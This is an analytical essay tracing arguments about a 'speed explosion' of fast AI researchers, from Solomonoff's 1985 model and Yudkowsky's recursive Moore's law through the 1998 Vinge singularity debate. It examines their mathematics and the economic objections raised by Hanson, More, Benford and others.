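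A dog that learns something can't write it down, explain it to another dog or build a theory on it, so its thousandth year is likely to be much like its tenth. Humans have language, and Hanson argued in his own comment that this marks a sharp break. He wrote that theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish systems that can express a wide range of claims from far more restricted ones. Animals have impressive specific skills but can do little to abstract from their experience or pass it on. Humans combine general language with many skills, so their tools and knowledge have kept growing with no clear limit in sight, even though their brains have changed little since people painted caves.

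A long human life at high speed might therefore achieve much more than a long dog's life. But human knowledge was built by billions of people, with new minds arriving in every generation, and a single fast mind would work alone. It isn't obvious that one cave painter, left alone for 57,500 years, would have invented the particle accelerator.

Hanson also argued that if goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, then people, who can, should be able to understand even much more capable minds in general terms. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this but still intuitively disagreed. He had also come to find a more modest picture of superhumanity plausible. The self-aware part of such a mind might be no deeper than a human, but vast unconscious processes would feed it extraordinarily good intuitions, which a faster clock would not supply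 either.

### Understanding and keeping up

Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, made the fullest case against a difference in kind. His thesis, which he called "very vague", was that all undamaged human beings and other sentient minds can comprehend the same range of things. He pictured human knowledge as a branching tree that grows inside a square containing all truths. A new mind might have the whole tree built in, so that the most advanced human theorems seemed as obvious to it as counting does to us, and it might grow new branches faster. But those branches would still be inside the square, and a broad-minded person with enough time and data could follow them.

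Sullivan allowed that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold. He compared this to the difference between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes, which is large but only a difference of degree. A difference in kind would be more like that between a computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no evidence that such a difference exists above the human level. His analogy may understate the memory problem. Someone who can't hold all the parts of an idea in mind at once can write them down and study them one at a time, but may never see how they fit together, and thinking faster won't fix that.

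Even so, he granted that there could be "a practical singularity", in which beings who think a thousand times faster than people "swamp us all". This is close to the pure speed argument. Sullivan accepts that humans might lose to the fast minds, even though he denies that those minds would have any thoughts humans could not eventually understand.

People could understand every result that fast minds produce and still fall behind, because there would be too many to learn. Suppose that minds at k = 1,000 do a thousand years of research in one calendar year, and that learning a result takes one per cent of the time it took to discover. An unaided human then needs ten years to learn one year of the fast minds' results, and falls another nine years behind each year. To keep up, a person would have to learn results in a thousandth of the time they took to discover, or learn only the small part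 that matters and trust the rest.

Sullivan thought this outcome was neither inevitable nor "entirely likely". He wrote that change looks bewildering to someone who imagines standing still while it goes past, but the people who cause it and follow it closely are moving too. At k = 1,000, however, even those people would fall behind a little later than everyone else, unless they could think faster themselves.

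## Fast researchers building faster computers (1985 to 1998)

Chip makers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades, a trend called Moore's law. The engineers' own thinking did not speed up over that time. In a speed explosion, the engineers are programs running on the chips they design, so each faster chip lets them design the next one sooner. In early versions of the argument, computing power went to infinity within a few years. Infinite computing power is impossible, so the useful question is how far this feedback would go before something slowed it down.

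### Solomonoff's growing community

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put the feedback into equations, though he used a growing number of machine researchers and not faster ones. He imagined that people had built a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in mathematics and science, and then kept buying more of them as computing got cheaper. He defined these quantities:

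- t is the time in years since the buying began.
- c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together. It starts at 1, which stands for the human community alone.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and also starts at 1.
- R is the yearly spending on machine researchers. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.
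- A is a constant that links the size of the community to the pace at which computing gets cheaper.

The model is then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

So the community grows by whatever the money buys, and computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff estimated that the cost of computing halved about every four years. With c fixed at 1, that makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. A community twice as large would halve the cost every two years.

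To see where the infinity comes from, rewrite the equation for x as dx/dt = Acx. Since x is also (dc/dt)/R, this becomes dx/dt = (A/R) × c × dc/dt, which integrates to x = 1 + (A/2R)(c² − 1). Putting that back into the equation for c gives

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Once c is large, growth is proportional to c². A community twice the size grows four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Exponential growth, which is proportional to size rather than to its square, stays finite on every future date.

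Solomonoff gave that time as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (Integrating his equation shows that each figure is about a tenth of a year too high.) A budget a hundred times smaller makes the wait less than five times longer, so spending matters far less than the feedback.

He thought R = 0.1 was realistic. Hardware equal to one human brain cost perhaps ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring the total down to 100 million, and ten million dollars a year would then buy a tenth of a community at the starting price. On these figures, the community takes about 5.3 years to double and another 4.5 to reach ten times its original size. It reaches a hundred times its original size only one year later, six weeks before the infinity.

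Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. Infinities in science, he wrote, usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations". He questioned the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. So far that had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see candidates for several more orders of magnitude, but beyond that he had only faith based on past performance. He forecast instead that the community would be at least a hundred times as large after 11 years. Even this would require very rapid progress in hardware, because his equation assumes that computing will be about 8,700 times cheaper by then. That is 13 halvings of cost, which would have taken 52 years at the old pace.

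Solomonoff compared the result to everything from relativity and the automobile to fusion bombs and digital computers arriving in a single year, when any one of them might take a person years to understand. The comparison assumes that a hundred times as many researchers get a hundred times as much done, although extra researchers help little with thinking that has to be done one step after another. Solomonoff suspected that machines would do better than that, and argued in an afterthought to the paper that human scientists exchange ideas through very narrow channels, mostly words, while the parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail.

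### Two subjective years

Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the argument relied on the researchers' speed instead of their number. In November 1996 he was arguing with Robin Hanson on the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed using technology to overcome human limits. Hanson had pointed out that each gain in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to achieve it. Yudkowsky replied that enhanced smartness wasn't necessary and "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". He reasoned that if computer power doubles every two years when humans do the research, it should double every two subjective years when computers do it. Computer power would then reach infinity four years after the computers reached human equivalence.

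In calendar time, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so their next two subjective years take one calendar year, and the two after that take six months:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

| Doubling | Speed ratio k of the researchers | Calendar time it takes | Time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 year | 1 year |
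| 3rd | 4 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 10th | 512 | 34 hours | 34 hours |
| 20th | 524,288 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |

The twentieth doubling brings the researchers to about k = 1,000,000. For the series to hold, they must design, manufacture and move themselves onto a new generation of computers in two minutes. Yudkowsky's two years include all the work of producing a hardware generation, but only the thinking gets faster as the researchers do.

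The four-year total also depends on when the researchers upgrade. In the series they work through each period on their old machines and switch at the end. Suppose instead that every small improvement speeds them up at once. Then k grows according to

dk/dt = (ln 2 / 2) × k²

One factor of k appears because growth is a percentage of the current speed, and the other because faster researchers produce that percentage sooner. Starting from k = 1, the solution is k = 1/(1 − (ln 2 / 2)t), which becomes infinite at t = 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years. The first doubling now takes 1.44 calendar years instead of two, because the researchers are already speeding up while they work on it. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the series, so the total is twice the length of the first. Switching machines twice per doubling gives an intermediate total of about 3.4 years.

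In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) credits Solomonoff with the series of two years, one year and half a year. Solomonoff's paper describes the same kind of feedback, but with cost halving every four years and a growing headcount.

### Harder doublings and fixed waits

Yudkowsky said that recursive Moore's law would outrun any task, however steeply its difficulty rose. This is wrong, and a small change to the series shows where it fails. Let each doubling take r times as much work as the last. Doubling number n then takes 2 × r<sup>n−1</sup> subjective years, and researchers who have already doubled their speed n − 1 times get through it in 2 × (r/2)<sup>n−1</sup> calendar years. For r below 2 these times add up to

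total = 4/(2 − r) years

With r = 1, the doublings add up to Yudkowsky's four years. With r = 1.5 they add up to eight years, and with r = 1.9 to forty. At r = 2 the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years, as it did when humans did the research, and speed never becomes infinite. If r is 2.5, the doublings take 2 years, 2.5 years, then a little over 3, which is the slowdown Hanson suggested.

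A fixed wait in each doubling prevents speed from becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose that the original two years consist of 18 months of thinking and six months of external waiting, for example while a factory makes the chips. If r = 1, the thinking for all the doublings together never exceeds three calendar years, but each doubling also adds its own six months of waiting. The researchers reach k = 1,000 after about eight years and k = 1,000,000 after about 13, compared with 20 and 40 years if every doubling had kept taking two years. The doublings soon settle down to one every six months, which is exponential growth at four times the old pace. Making doublings harder delays this but doesn't change the final pace, so long as r stays below 2.

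Ord proves a general version of this result. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some fixed minimum, only finitely many trips fit before any given date, and the model can't reach infinity however much each trip adds. If the trips get short quickly enough, the gains from each needn't be large. Ord reports that Hans Moravec later found the speed doesn't have to double each time. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and each generation takes two subjective years of work, the whole infinite series takes about 3.3 calendar years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit, so the model doesn't reach infinity by any finite date.

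Ord thinks it very unlikely that people or machines could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it more plausible that growth would speed up as machines took over the research, settle into a much faster exponential, and then level off. Accelerating growth in AI would therefore be some evidence of feedback, but it wouldn't show that growth was on course to become infinite in a finite time. Even so, a doubling every six months, or every six weeks, could leave unaided humans far behind.

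### Computers were already designing computers

Hanson objected to the whole argument in September 1996, before Yudkowsky posted his series. He argued that if the pace of doubling depended strongly on the number of researchers, computer firms would hire many more of them, and if it depended on their intelligence, firms would pay a higher premium for clever ones. He thought good ideas were plentiful and the big expense was the "grunge work" of trying them out, which depended on the size of the world market for computers. He expected uploads and AIs to raise the growth rate, but not to set off a sudden burst of ever-accelerating growth.

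The point about trying ideas out has held up better than the one about hiring. A firm that speeds up the whole industry shares the benefit with its rivals and customers, so it may stop hiring long before extra researchers stop being useful.

When Yudkowsky's series appeared, Hanson answered in two lines that computer power isn't smartness and that the claim about subjective years needed a more detailed argument. William Kitchen, another member of the list, thought the smartness objection failed because more speed is enough if the machines begin at human level. But he found a flaw in the claim about subjective years. The series treats human designers as a constant, although computers had been making them more capable all along. Designers had programs that laid out circuits, checked them against design rules and simulated their behaviour, and even spreadsheets helped. The number of designers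 had also grown greatly. Even so, each doubling still took about two years. Kitchen therefore expected intelligent machines to give "a shorter, but still constant" doubling time, with the usual lulls and bursts.

Hal Finney made a similar point two weeks later, and thought the existing feedback was why progress was exponential. He also noted that if everyone lived and thought ten times faster, progress would be ten times faster by the clock but no faster as they experienced it. People still thinking at the old speed, however, would see the full tenfold change.

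Eugene Leitl denied that useful computer power was still doubling. He argued that memory bandwidth was hardly rising and that bloated software used up the remaining gains. He wrote that his home machine two generations earlier had started up in about a second. The series holds only if the researchers' own program runs twice as fast on each new machine, and doubling the number of transistors doesn't guarantee that.

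Sullivan returned to this feedback loop in September 1998. In a message preserved in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, he doubted that engineers could build current chips without the previous ones, at least not in two years. He divided design into thinking up possibilities, evaluating them and remembering them. People had moved much of the remembering to paper and much of the evaluating to computers, which left the brain free to come up with ideas. The obvious next step was for computers to generate ideas too. He didn't see why this should make growth explosive when the earlier steps had only kept it exponential.

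There is a fairly good answer to him, and to Kitchen and Finney. As long as humans supply the ideas, the speed of their thinking limits the gain from faster tools, just as waiting on the outside world limits a fast mind. Once a program supplies the ideas, that limit disappears, and a faster chip speeds up all of the thinking. So steady progress with human designers doesn't mean progress would stay steady without them. The steady pace does suggest that the doublings have been getting harder, since better tools and more people haven't made them come sooner.

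Yudkowsky returned to the question ten years later in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). He asked readers to imagine that engineers at the chip maker Intel had to work with computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes that revealed none of the later technology. He couldn't say exactly what would happen, but he thought it badly wrong to suppose that the old computers would return progress to its 1998 level, or that the future ones would make it ten times faster. In his view, better tools had helped human designers, but much less than the tools themselves had improved.

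### Hanson's test and the "least-case" reply

Hanson made his most detailed criticism on 18 September 1998. Yudkowsky's essay *Staring Into the Singularity* had set out the series at more length. Hanson called the essay the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, but he asked what exactly was supposed to determine the doubling time.

Hanson argued that the pace of hardware progress had not tracked humanity's total thinking power. The population had grown greatly for a long time while computer hardware didn't improve at all, and it had tripled since 1930 without a proportional drop in hardware's doubling time. He believed that the amount of thought put into hardware research didn't explain the record of the past half century either, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He doubted that putting crowds of people to work on computers in 1700 would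 have helped much, and he thought no one would expect the doubling time to halve if the industry doubled its research staff next year.

All of this evidence concerns the number of researchers, while the series concerns their speed, which also shortens the time that serial thought takes. Hanson's 1700 example is harder to answer. A faster thinker in 1700 would still have needed precise machine tools, pure materials and a great deal of undiscovered physics.

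Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the passage as an introduction to positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He agreed that the recursive Moore's law scenario "does not describe a plausible situation". He said nothing justified continuing the doublings forever, or assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities and doubling time as human researchers. The scenario also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought, which was why he had called it pessimistic.

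This was only partly a retreat. In 1996 Yudkowsky had put the doubling claim first in an outline for a pamphlet, as the easiest argument to understand and an "attention-catcher". Sullivan warned him that the readers most worth persuading would see through it and then distrust everything else. But Yudkowsky had also given the series to Hanson as a direct answer to a serious objection, without suggesting that it was only an illustration.

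He still defended the scenario as a "least-case argument". A sceptic who accepts that the world would be unrecognisable to us after a million or a billion years already agrees that such a change is possible, and merely expects it to happen at a comfortable speed. But fast minds could live through those years in very little calendar time, so the human rate of progress can't be used to predict how soon the change would come.

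This comparison is a good reply to someone who thinks that nothing very strange could ever happen. It does much less to show that change would be sudden, because it assumes the speeds that the series was meant to explain. In the series, reaching k = 1,000,000 takes only about forty subjective years of research. At that speed, a million subjective years would take one more calendar year, and a billion would take a thousand, unless the doublings continued. The comparison also treats a million years of one research group's thought as equivalent to a million years of human history.

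### How much harder chip research became

The figures that Hanson asked for came about twenty years later. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, reported that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Hanson was right that the doubling time had not shrunk in line with the research effort. His argument about hiring is weaker, because the industry did hire on an enormous scale, and needed to just to maintain the same pace.

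The speed explosion depends on how much harder each doubling was than the one before. *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), The Register's article about the working paper, put the yearly fall in semiconductor research productivity at 6.8%. Over a two-year doubling that comes to about 15% more work, so r is about 1.15. An 18-fold rise spread over some 21 doublings gives the same answer. With r = 1.15, the formula gives a total of 4.7 years instead of Yudkowsky's four, so the best-known evidence that research is getting harder would delay his infinity by about eight months.

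The philosopher David Thorstad draws a more sceptical conclusion from this kind of evidence in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that researchers use up the easy ideas first, so AI progress should slow down unless research effort grows very quickly. But research effort does grow very quickly in the speed explosion, doubling with every round while the work required rises by only 15%. Thorstad also points to bottlenecks and physical limits, which don't depend on r and are more serious obstacles for the series.

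One reason 1.15 is probably too low is that the estimate counts researchers but not the improvement in their tools, which was Kitchen's point. If each doubling of computer power also made human designers 41% faster, while doublings kept taking two years, then the work per doubling must have grown by a factor of 1.15 × 1.41, and r is about 1.63. The infinity then arrives after nearly 11 years. If the tools made designers 74% faster each time, r is 2 and it never arrives. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment about Intel, ten years of progress, at 18 months per doubling, makes computers about a hundred times more powerful. If that speeds designers up by less than ten times, as he believed, the tools add less than 41% per doubling. But his figure is a guess, and he didn't work at Intel.

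The other reason is that Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The money paid for equipment as well as people. An estimate of r from such data therefore reflects thinkers and laboratories growing together, whereas in the speed explosion the thinkers speed up while the laboratories stay the same.

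### From chips to software

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) began to move the feedback away from hardware by describing an AI that rewrites its own program. Its hardware stays fixed at first and improves only over months, but a more intelligent program can make its own code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again. The process sustains itself if each gain leads to another at least as large, but the AI gets stuck if each gain is smaller than the last. Yudkowsky offered no numbers for these gains. He conceded that an AI might stay at human level for years, through two or three more doublings of hardware, and guessed that this would last at most ten years.

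The debate has since taken a similar form. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because developers can put a better AI system to work on the next one almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. That makes the feedback more like Solomonoff's growing community than Yudkowsky's ever-faster minds.

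Economists describe the difficulty of such research by its returns, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research to date doubles. Returns above 1 mean that progress accelerates once AI does all the research. The formula r = 2<sup>1/returns</sup> converts returns to r, so returns of 1 correspond to r = 2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) collects published estimates of returns and adds a new one for inference, the running of trained models. The table converts several of these estimates and includes the figure for chips. Its last column shows the stepped series again, with the first doubling taking one year.

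| Field | Returns | r | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 2.30 | Never |
| AI inference | 1.07 | 1.91 | 22 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 1.73 | 7.5 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.44 | 3.6 |
| Chip density | About 5 | 1.15 | 2.4 |

The software estimates are close to the threshold and very uncertain. Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 has a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Besides crossing the threshold, self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

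Chan and colleagues are somewhat more confident. They average estimates from three areas of AI research, with returns between 1.2 and 1.9, and find that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is more than ten times faster after about 17 months. The averaged estimates are generous in implying that twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast, since one would expect some of them to duplicate each other's work. If twice the researchers only double the pace, and the returns stay the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. Either way, the result depends on the returns, and for two of the three areas the 90% interval extends below 1.

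The historical data may also overstate the returns to software research. Chan and colleagues note that computing hardware was growing rapidly during the years the estimates cover, and some improvements that look like better algorithms may have worked only because of that growth. If so, returns would be lower with hardware fixed. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise the estimated returns.

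A fixed wait would rule out the infinity in software too. The most obvious such wait is the training run for a new model, which can take three months or more. Developers can avoid part of this wait by improving existing models, though nobody knows how much progress that would allow. If every doubling of efficiency needed a new three-month run, efficiency could grow at most sixteenfold in a year, however fast the researchers thought.

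## The objections of 1998: one jump, slow institutions and slow experiments

For the 1998 debate about Vinge's Singularity, Hanson listed 34 people, himself included, and asked each for a comment. Thirteen wrote one: the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, the physicist Michael Nielsen, and Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Hanson. Vinge replied to all of them, and anyone could join the argument on the Extropians mailing list for two weeks in September. Good, Drexler, Minsky and Moravec, who had supplied most of the early figures comparing brains with machines, were among the 34 but didn't comment.

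Vinge noted that critics most often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. The objections that matter for the speed argument came from people who mostly granted that somebody could build a fast human-level mind, but doubted that the rest of the world would speed up with it.

### One jump in output

Hanson argued in his comment that a faster clock cuts the cost of certain kinds of production once, and therefore brings "a one-time jump in world product", which hardly implies faster growth afterwards.

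To see the difference, suppose that thinking makes up a third of an economy's production costs, and that fast minds cut that third almost to nothing. The other two-thirds remain, so the same resources yield at most 50% more output. The table starts from an output of 100.

| Years later | 3% growth | One jump of 50%, then 3% growth | No jump, but 6% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
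| 10 | 134 | 202 | 179 |
| 20 | 181 | 271 | 321 |
| 50 | 438 | 658 | 1,842 |

After the jump, output stays 50% above where it would have been. The economy with the higher growth rate starts behind but overtakes the other after about 14 years and ends up nearly three times as large.

A faster machine next year would bring another jump, but a smaller one. If thinking initially accounts for a third of all costs, the first doubling of its speed raises output by 20%, the second by 11% and the third by 6%, because each doubling leaves less thinking cost to remove.

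Hanson's objection, taken literally, fails if the fast minds use their gain to become faster still, as in a speed explosion, because there is then more than one jump. But all the jumps together still raise output by no more than 50% unless the fast minds also find ways to cut the other two-thirds of the cost. They would have to do that through research, and the objection is weakest there because faster research can raise output repeatedly.

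How long that lasts depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose an economy's productivity doubles every twenty years. Each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, so the economy doubles its research effort every twenty years too. Then all its researchers become 1,024 times faster and never speed up again. If nothing else holds them up, productivity doubles ten times in the next twenty years instead of once. The following twenty years bring only 1.6 doublings, the twenty after that 1.2, and growth falls back towards its old rate. An economist could fairly call this a one-time jump, but it would leave output about a thousand times higher than it would otherwise have been.

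A few months earlier, Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, had explained why he expected any single technology to do much less. Production needs land, energy, machines, trained people, distribution and regulatory approval, and making one of these far cheaper usually adds little to the final output. Even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, he wrote, the effect would be minor at first, because most of what customers pay covers delivery. Similarly, he thought other physical processes would slow an economy down however fast its computers ran.

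The paper also works out what very fast growth would require of investments. In its simple model, the yearly return that savers demand is

r = p + a × g

Here p is the rate at which people discount the future, about 3% a year, g is the growth of consumption per person, and a is people's aversion to risk, which Hanson took to be about 1. With g at 2%, as in the 1990s, r is 5%. For consumption per person to grow by 40% a year, r would have to be 43%, and the worst project that anyone still invested in would have to return that much. Fast minds might make a new drug or program enormously profitable, but they would have to do the same for ordinary investments such as a car park. Very high returns on the best projects don't help much, because rival firms use up the excess by racing to start those projects first.

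Yet Hanson soon described a technology that might meet this condition. In *Singularity*, a message to the same list on 27 September, just after the debate, Hanson (1998) said he had never denied that a Singularity would happen. He had denied only that its proponents had offered a coherent argument for it. He thought the strongest case was historical. The time the world economy takes to double had fallen in several fairly distinct steps, and another such step might bring it down to about two years. His best guess at a cause was that uploads or AIs would remove the limit that labour force growth places on economic growth.

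Three days later, Hanson announced *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), a model in which machines that replace human workers raise steady growth rates tenfold or more. In a later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40%, so the economy doubles roughly every two years. At first, machines take only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and wages rise. Once they do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices.

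Growth speeds up in this model because firms can manufacture workers. The human population grows slowly, which limits how many people firms can hire, but a firm could invest this year's profits in more machine workers and next year's larger profits in still more. This would work even if each machine thought no faster than a person. So Hanson's analysis allows for very fast growth, but mostly from the number of minds rather than their speed.

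Speed might even discourage reinvestment. Hanson had pointed out in 1994 that interest rates would seem smaller to a fast upload, making investment less attractive. At k = 1,000, an investment that grows by 40% in a calendar year grows by only about 0.03% in a subjective one. An upload with ordinary human impatience, which discounts the future by about 3% per subjective year, would rather spend the money. An AI designed to be patient would not have this problem.

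### More's "Surge"

Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive at some point, and he thought that speeding it up would probably lead easily to weak superhumanity. But he wrote that a superfast human intelligence would still need the cooperation of slower minds and would have to run experiments and wait for the results. Its imagination and its ability to handle long chains of reasoning would also still be limited, he wrote.

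Limited imagination and trouble with long reasoning are weaknesses of the mind itself. More is probably right about imagination, since a faster chemist can try many more of her usual ideas without having any unusual ones. Whether he is right about long reasoning is less clear. A mathematician who gives up on a proof because it would take her ten years could finish it in under four days at k = 1,000. But if she gives up because she can't keep track of the argument, speed won't help her.

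More also asked why fast AIs should be able to raise intelligence when human cognitive scientists, who already had human-level minds, had not. Cognitive science was then about forty years old, and at k = 1,000, forty years of thought take about two weeks. The failure of human researchers therefore suggests only that fast minds would need more than two weeks. His objection is stronger if the research depends on experiments with living brains, which faster thinking would not speed up.

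A fast mind depends on slower minds and on experiments, which limits its effect on the world however well it thinks. A superintelligence would need "plenty of money and the cooperation of others", More wrote, and would mostly have to work at the pace of the large organisations around it. If a regulator takes six months to answer an application, a mind at k = 1,000 waits 500 subjective years for the reply. It can work on other things meanwhile, but it can't use what the regulator hasn't yet approved.

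More's evidence was the history of office computers. Businesses had used them widely for decades, but productivity had apparently begun to rise only in the few years before he wrote, as firms reorganised their work around the machines. He expected superintelligence to spread through the economy similarly and speed up other activities as it did. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," he wrote, because he thought progress would accelerate but not vertically.

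He thought a few superfast minds would make little difference, while millions working together would bring "impressively swift improvements". He gave no speed ratio, so it is hard to tell how much thinking either group would do. He added that human communities could keep up with a fast AI by dividing the work among their members, but that doesn't hold when each step of thought depends on the one before.

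More's objection is convincing against the idea that everything would change within days. The speed argument can still hold if the change is slower, as long as the fast minds act before other people can respond. A surge that took ten years might be too quick for a government that needs fifteen to agree on a treaty.

Two of the other commentators tried to answer him or the general worry about delay. In *Singularity*, a message of 8 September, Bostrom (1998) starts from a general assembler, a machine that can build almost anything atom by atom. People use it to scan human brains and to build a computer of Drexler's design, which is the size of a sugar cube and has a million times the brain's processing power. If all that power goes into speed, the uploaded minds live through more than 2,000 subjective years in a day. They also control a molecular laboratory that works at molecular speeds, so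 they don't have to rely on humans for trial and error. Within 24 hours, given enough raw materials, they could build larger computers, as well as machines to fetch more materials.

This would be a good answer if such a laboratory existed. But More had already made an exception for "full-blown nanotechnology and robotics" that arrived before the superintelligence, so Bostrom was describing the one case in which More expected fast physical change. In his own comment, Bostrom agreed that without nanotechnology the most radical changes, such as turning the Earth into a giant computer within days, would presumably not happen. Nobody has built a general assembler, and a fast mind that had to invent one would need ordinary laboratories.

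Yudkowsky (1998) called More's doubt about going beyond human level the best objection anyone had raised, and in *Human AI to superhuman* he offered a reason for it. All humans have much the same level of intelligence, so that level might mark a bottleneck where AIs would get stuck too. He replied that inefficient software could leave an AI with spare computing power. Suppose the first AI able to redesign itself needs a hundred times the brain's computing power because its programmers did a clumsy job. Once it has made itself as efficient as a brain, it needs only 1% of its hardware to maintain its old level of intelligence and can use the other 99% to go further. If the programmers did a good job, the AI has no such reserve, and he conceded that it might then stay at human level for years.

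This reserve could increase speed as well as intelligence. At best, a clumsy AI that ran at human speed would reach k = 100 without new hardware, so it wouldn't have to wait for a factory. It would still have to wait for experiments and other people, and Yudkowsky's reply mostly relied on nanotechnology to deal with those delays.

### Benford's resistance

Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, wrote two short paragraphs. His only comment on the Singularity was that most of humanity would not take part, because "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He meant that nothing works perfectly, and that glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any group that tried to pull away from everyone else.

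This is mathematically true only for some kinds of resistance. Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and grows according to dx/dt = x², which makes it infinite at time 1. Ordinary drag, in proportion to x, may not be enough to stop it. If we subtract x/2 from the growth, x still becomes infinite, at about time 1.4. If we subtract x³/1,000 instead, the resistance eventually cancels the growth and x levels off at 1,000. Even then, x comes within 1% of that level at about time 1.01, just after it would have become infinite without resistance. Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite and said he had never meant that anything would. For people outside the group, the important thing is how high and how soon the growth levels off, and Benford estimated neither.

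Benford's other point has lasted better. He wrote that members of the fast minority could go beyond everyone else in their ideas, but would have to deal with the rest of humanity to command physical power. They would still have bodies or machines to protect and supply, since even a fast mind running on a machine stops if someone cuts off its electricity, and the people left behind might be angry or envious.

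Vinge disagreed only with this last claim. He thought it plausible that the "transcendent critters" would soon have their own infrastructure and not depend much on those who stayed behind. But the dispute is about the period before then, when the fast minds still depend on other people's power stations and factories. To get their own, they need builders, land and materials. Their speed helps them plan the construction but doesn't shorten physical steps such as the setting of concrete.

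Dependence may not restrain them much, however, if suppliers are happy to be paid. A fast mind could earn money from software or designs and buy electricity as any other customer does. Benford seems to have expected resentment to get in the way, and it might, but the customers would also have reasons to keep the arrangement going. (Anders Sandberg's comment asked what it would take for the first owner of a technology to dominate everyone else, and set demanding conditions.)

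### Fast laboratories and slow society

The discussion on the mailing list soon turned to timing. On 7 September, Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* that most people would accept that their descendants might do almost anything in a billion years, but that Vinge had made the radical claim that it might take only a few years after superhuman AI appeared. Hanson read him as saying that rates of progress rise with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computer processors had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress.

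The earlier speed-up shows that progress can accelerate for other reasons, such as larger populations, writing and trade, but not that faster minds would have no effect. The record of computers is better evidence, but the obvious explanation is that computers did so little of the work. If they take over 1% of all work and do it a million times faster, total output rises by about 1%.

Hal Finney gave this kind of answer on the same day. He suspected that simple simulations make little difference, but that much larger and more accurate ones might cross a threshold and greatly speed up progress. He also thought that computers still had too little power to matter, but would have more than all human brains together within a few decades. If computers had 1% of the world's brainpower and doubled their share relative to people every two years, they would match people in about 13 years and have a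 hundred times as much brainpower 13 years after that. Someone who looked only at the record before computers caught up would see hardly any effect.

Finney added that economic growth might be the wrong measure. Laboratories could produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them, and some people would then push ahead while others hung back and still others tried to hold society together. He called this "social shear", after the strain in a material whose parts slide in different directions, and warned that such strain often ends catastrophically.

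Hanson answered that there had always been far more ideas than anyone could implement, and that the rate at which society could absorb change had long limited economic growth. He thought that even if computer power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current pace, the economy might double every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

Hanson has the better argument about the economy as a whole. If hospitals already take years to adopt good treatments, a laboratory that proposes a thousand times as many won't make patients a thousand times healthier. But he doesn't answer Finney's worry about the people who push ahead. A laboratory can use its own discoveries without waiting for society to adopt them, most easily when the discovery is a better program for its own computers. Slow adoption elsewhere can then widen the laboratory's lead.

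Yudkowsky argued that progress is "obviously" proportional to processor speed, all else being equal, provided that problem-solving is the main bottleneck or that the tools for handling matter can work on the same timescale. That condition concedes much of what More had said. Past processors had made no difference, Yudkowsky wrote, because they were not intelligent. He also imagined everyone speeding up together, in which case a thousand subjective years of change might leave people enough time to enjoy it. On social shear, he thought feedback would carry a technology such as nanotechnology to the whole world or to none of it, not just to the rich parts.

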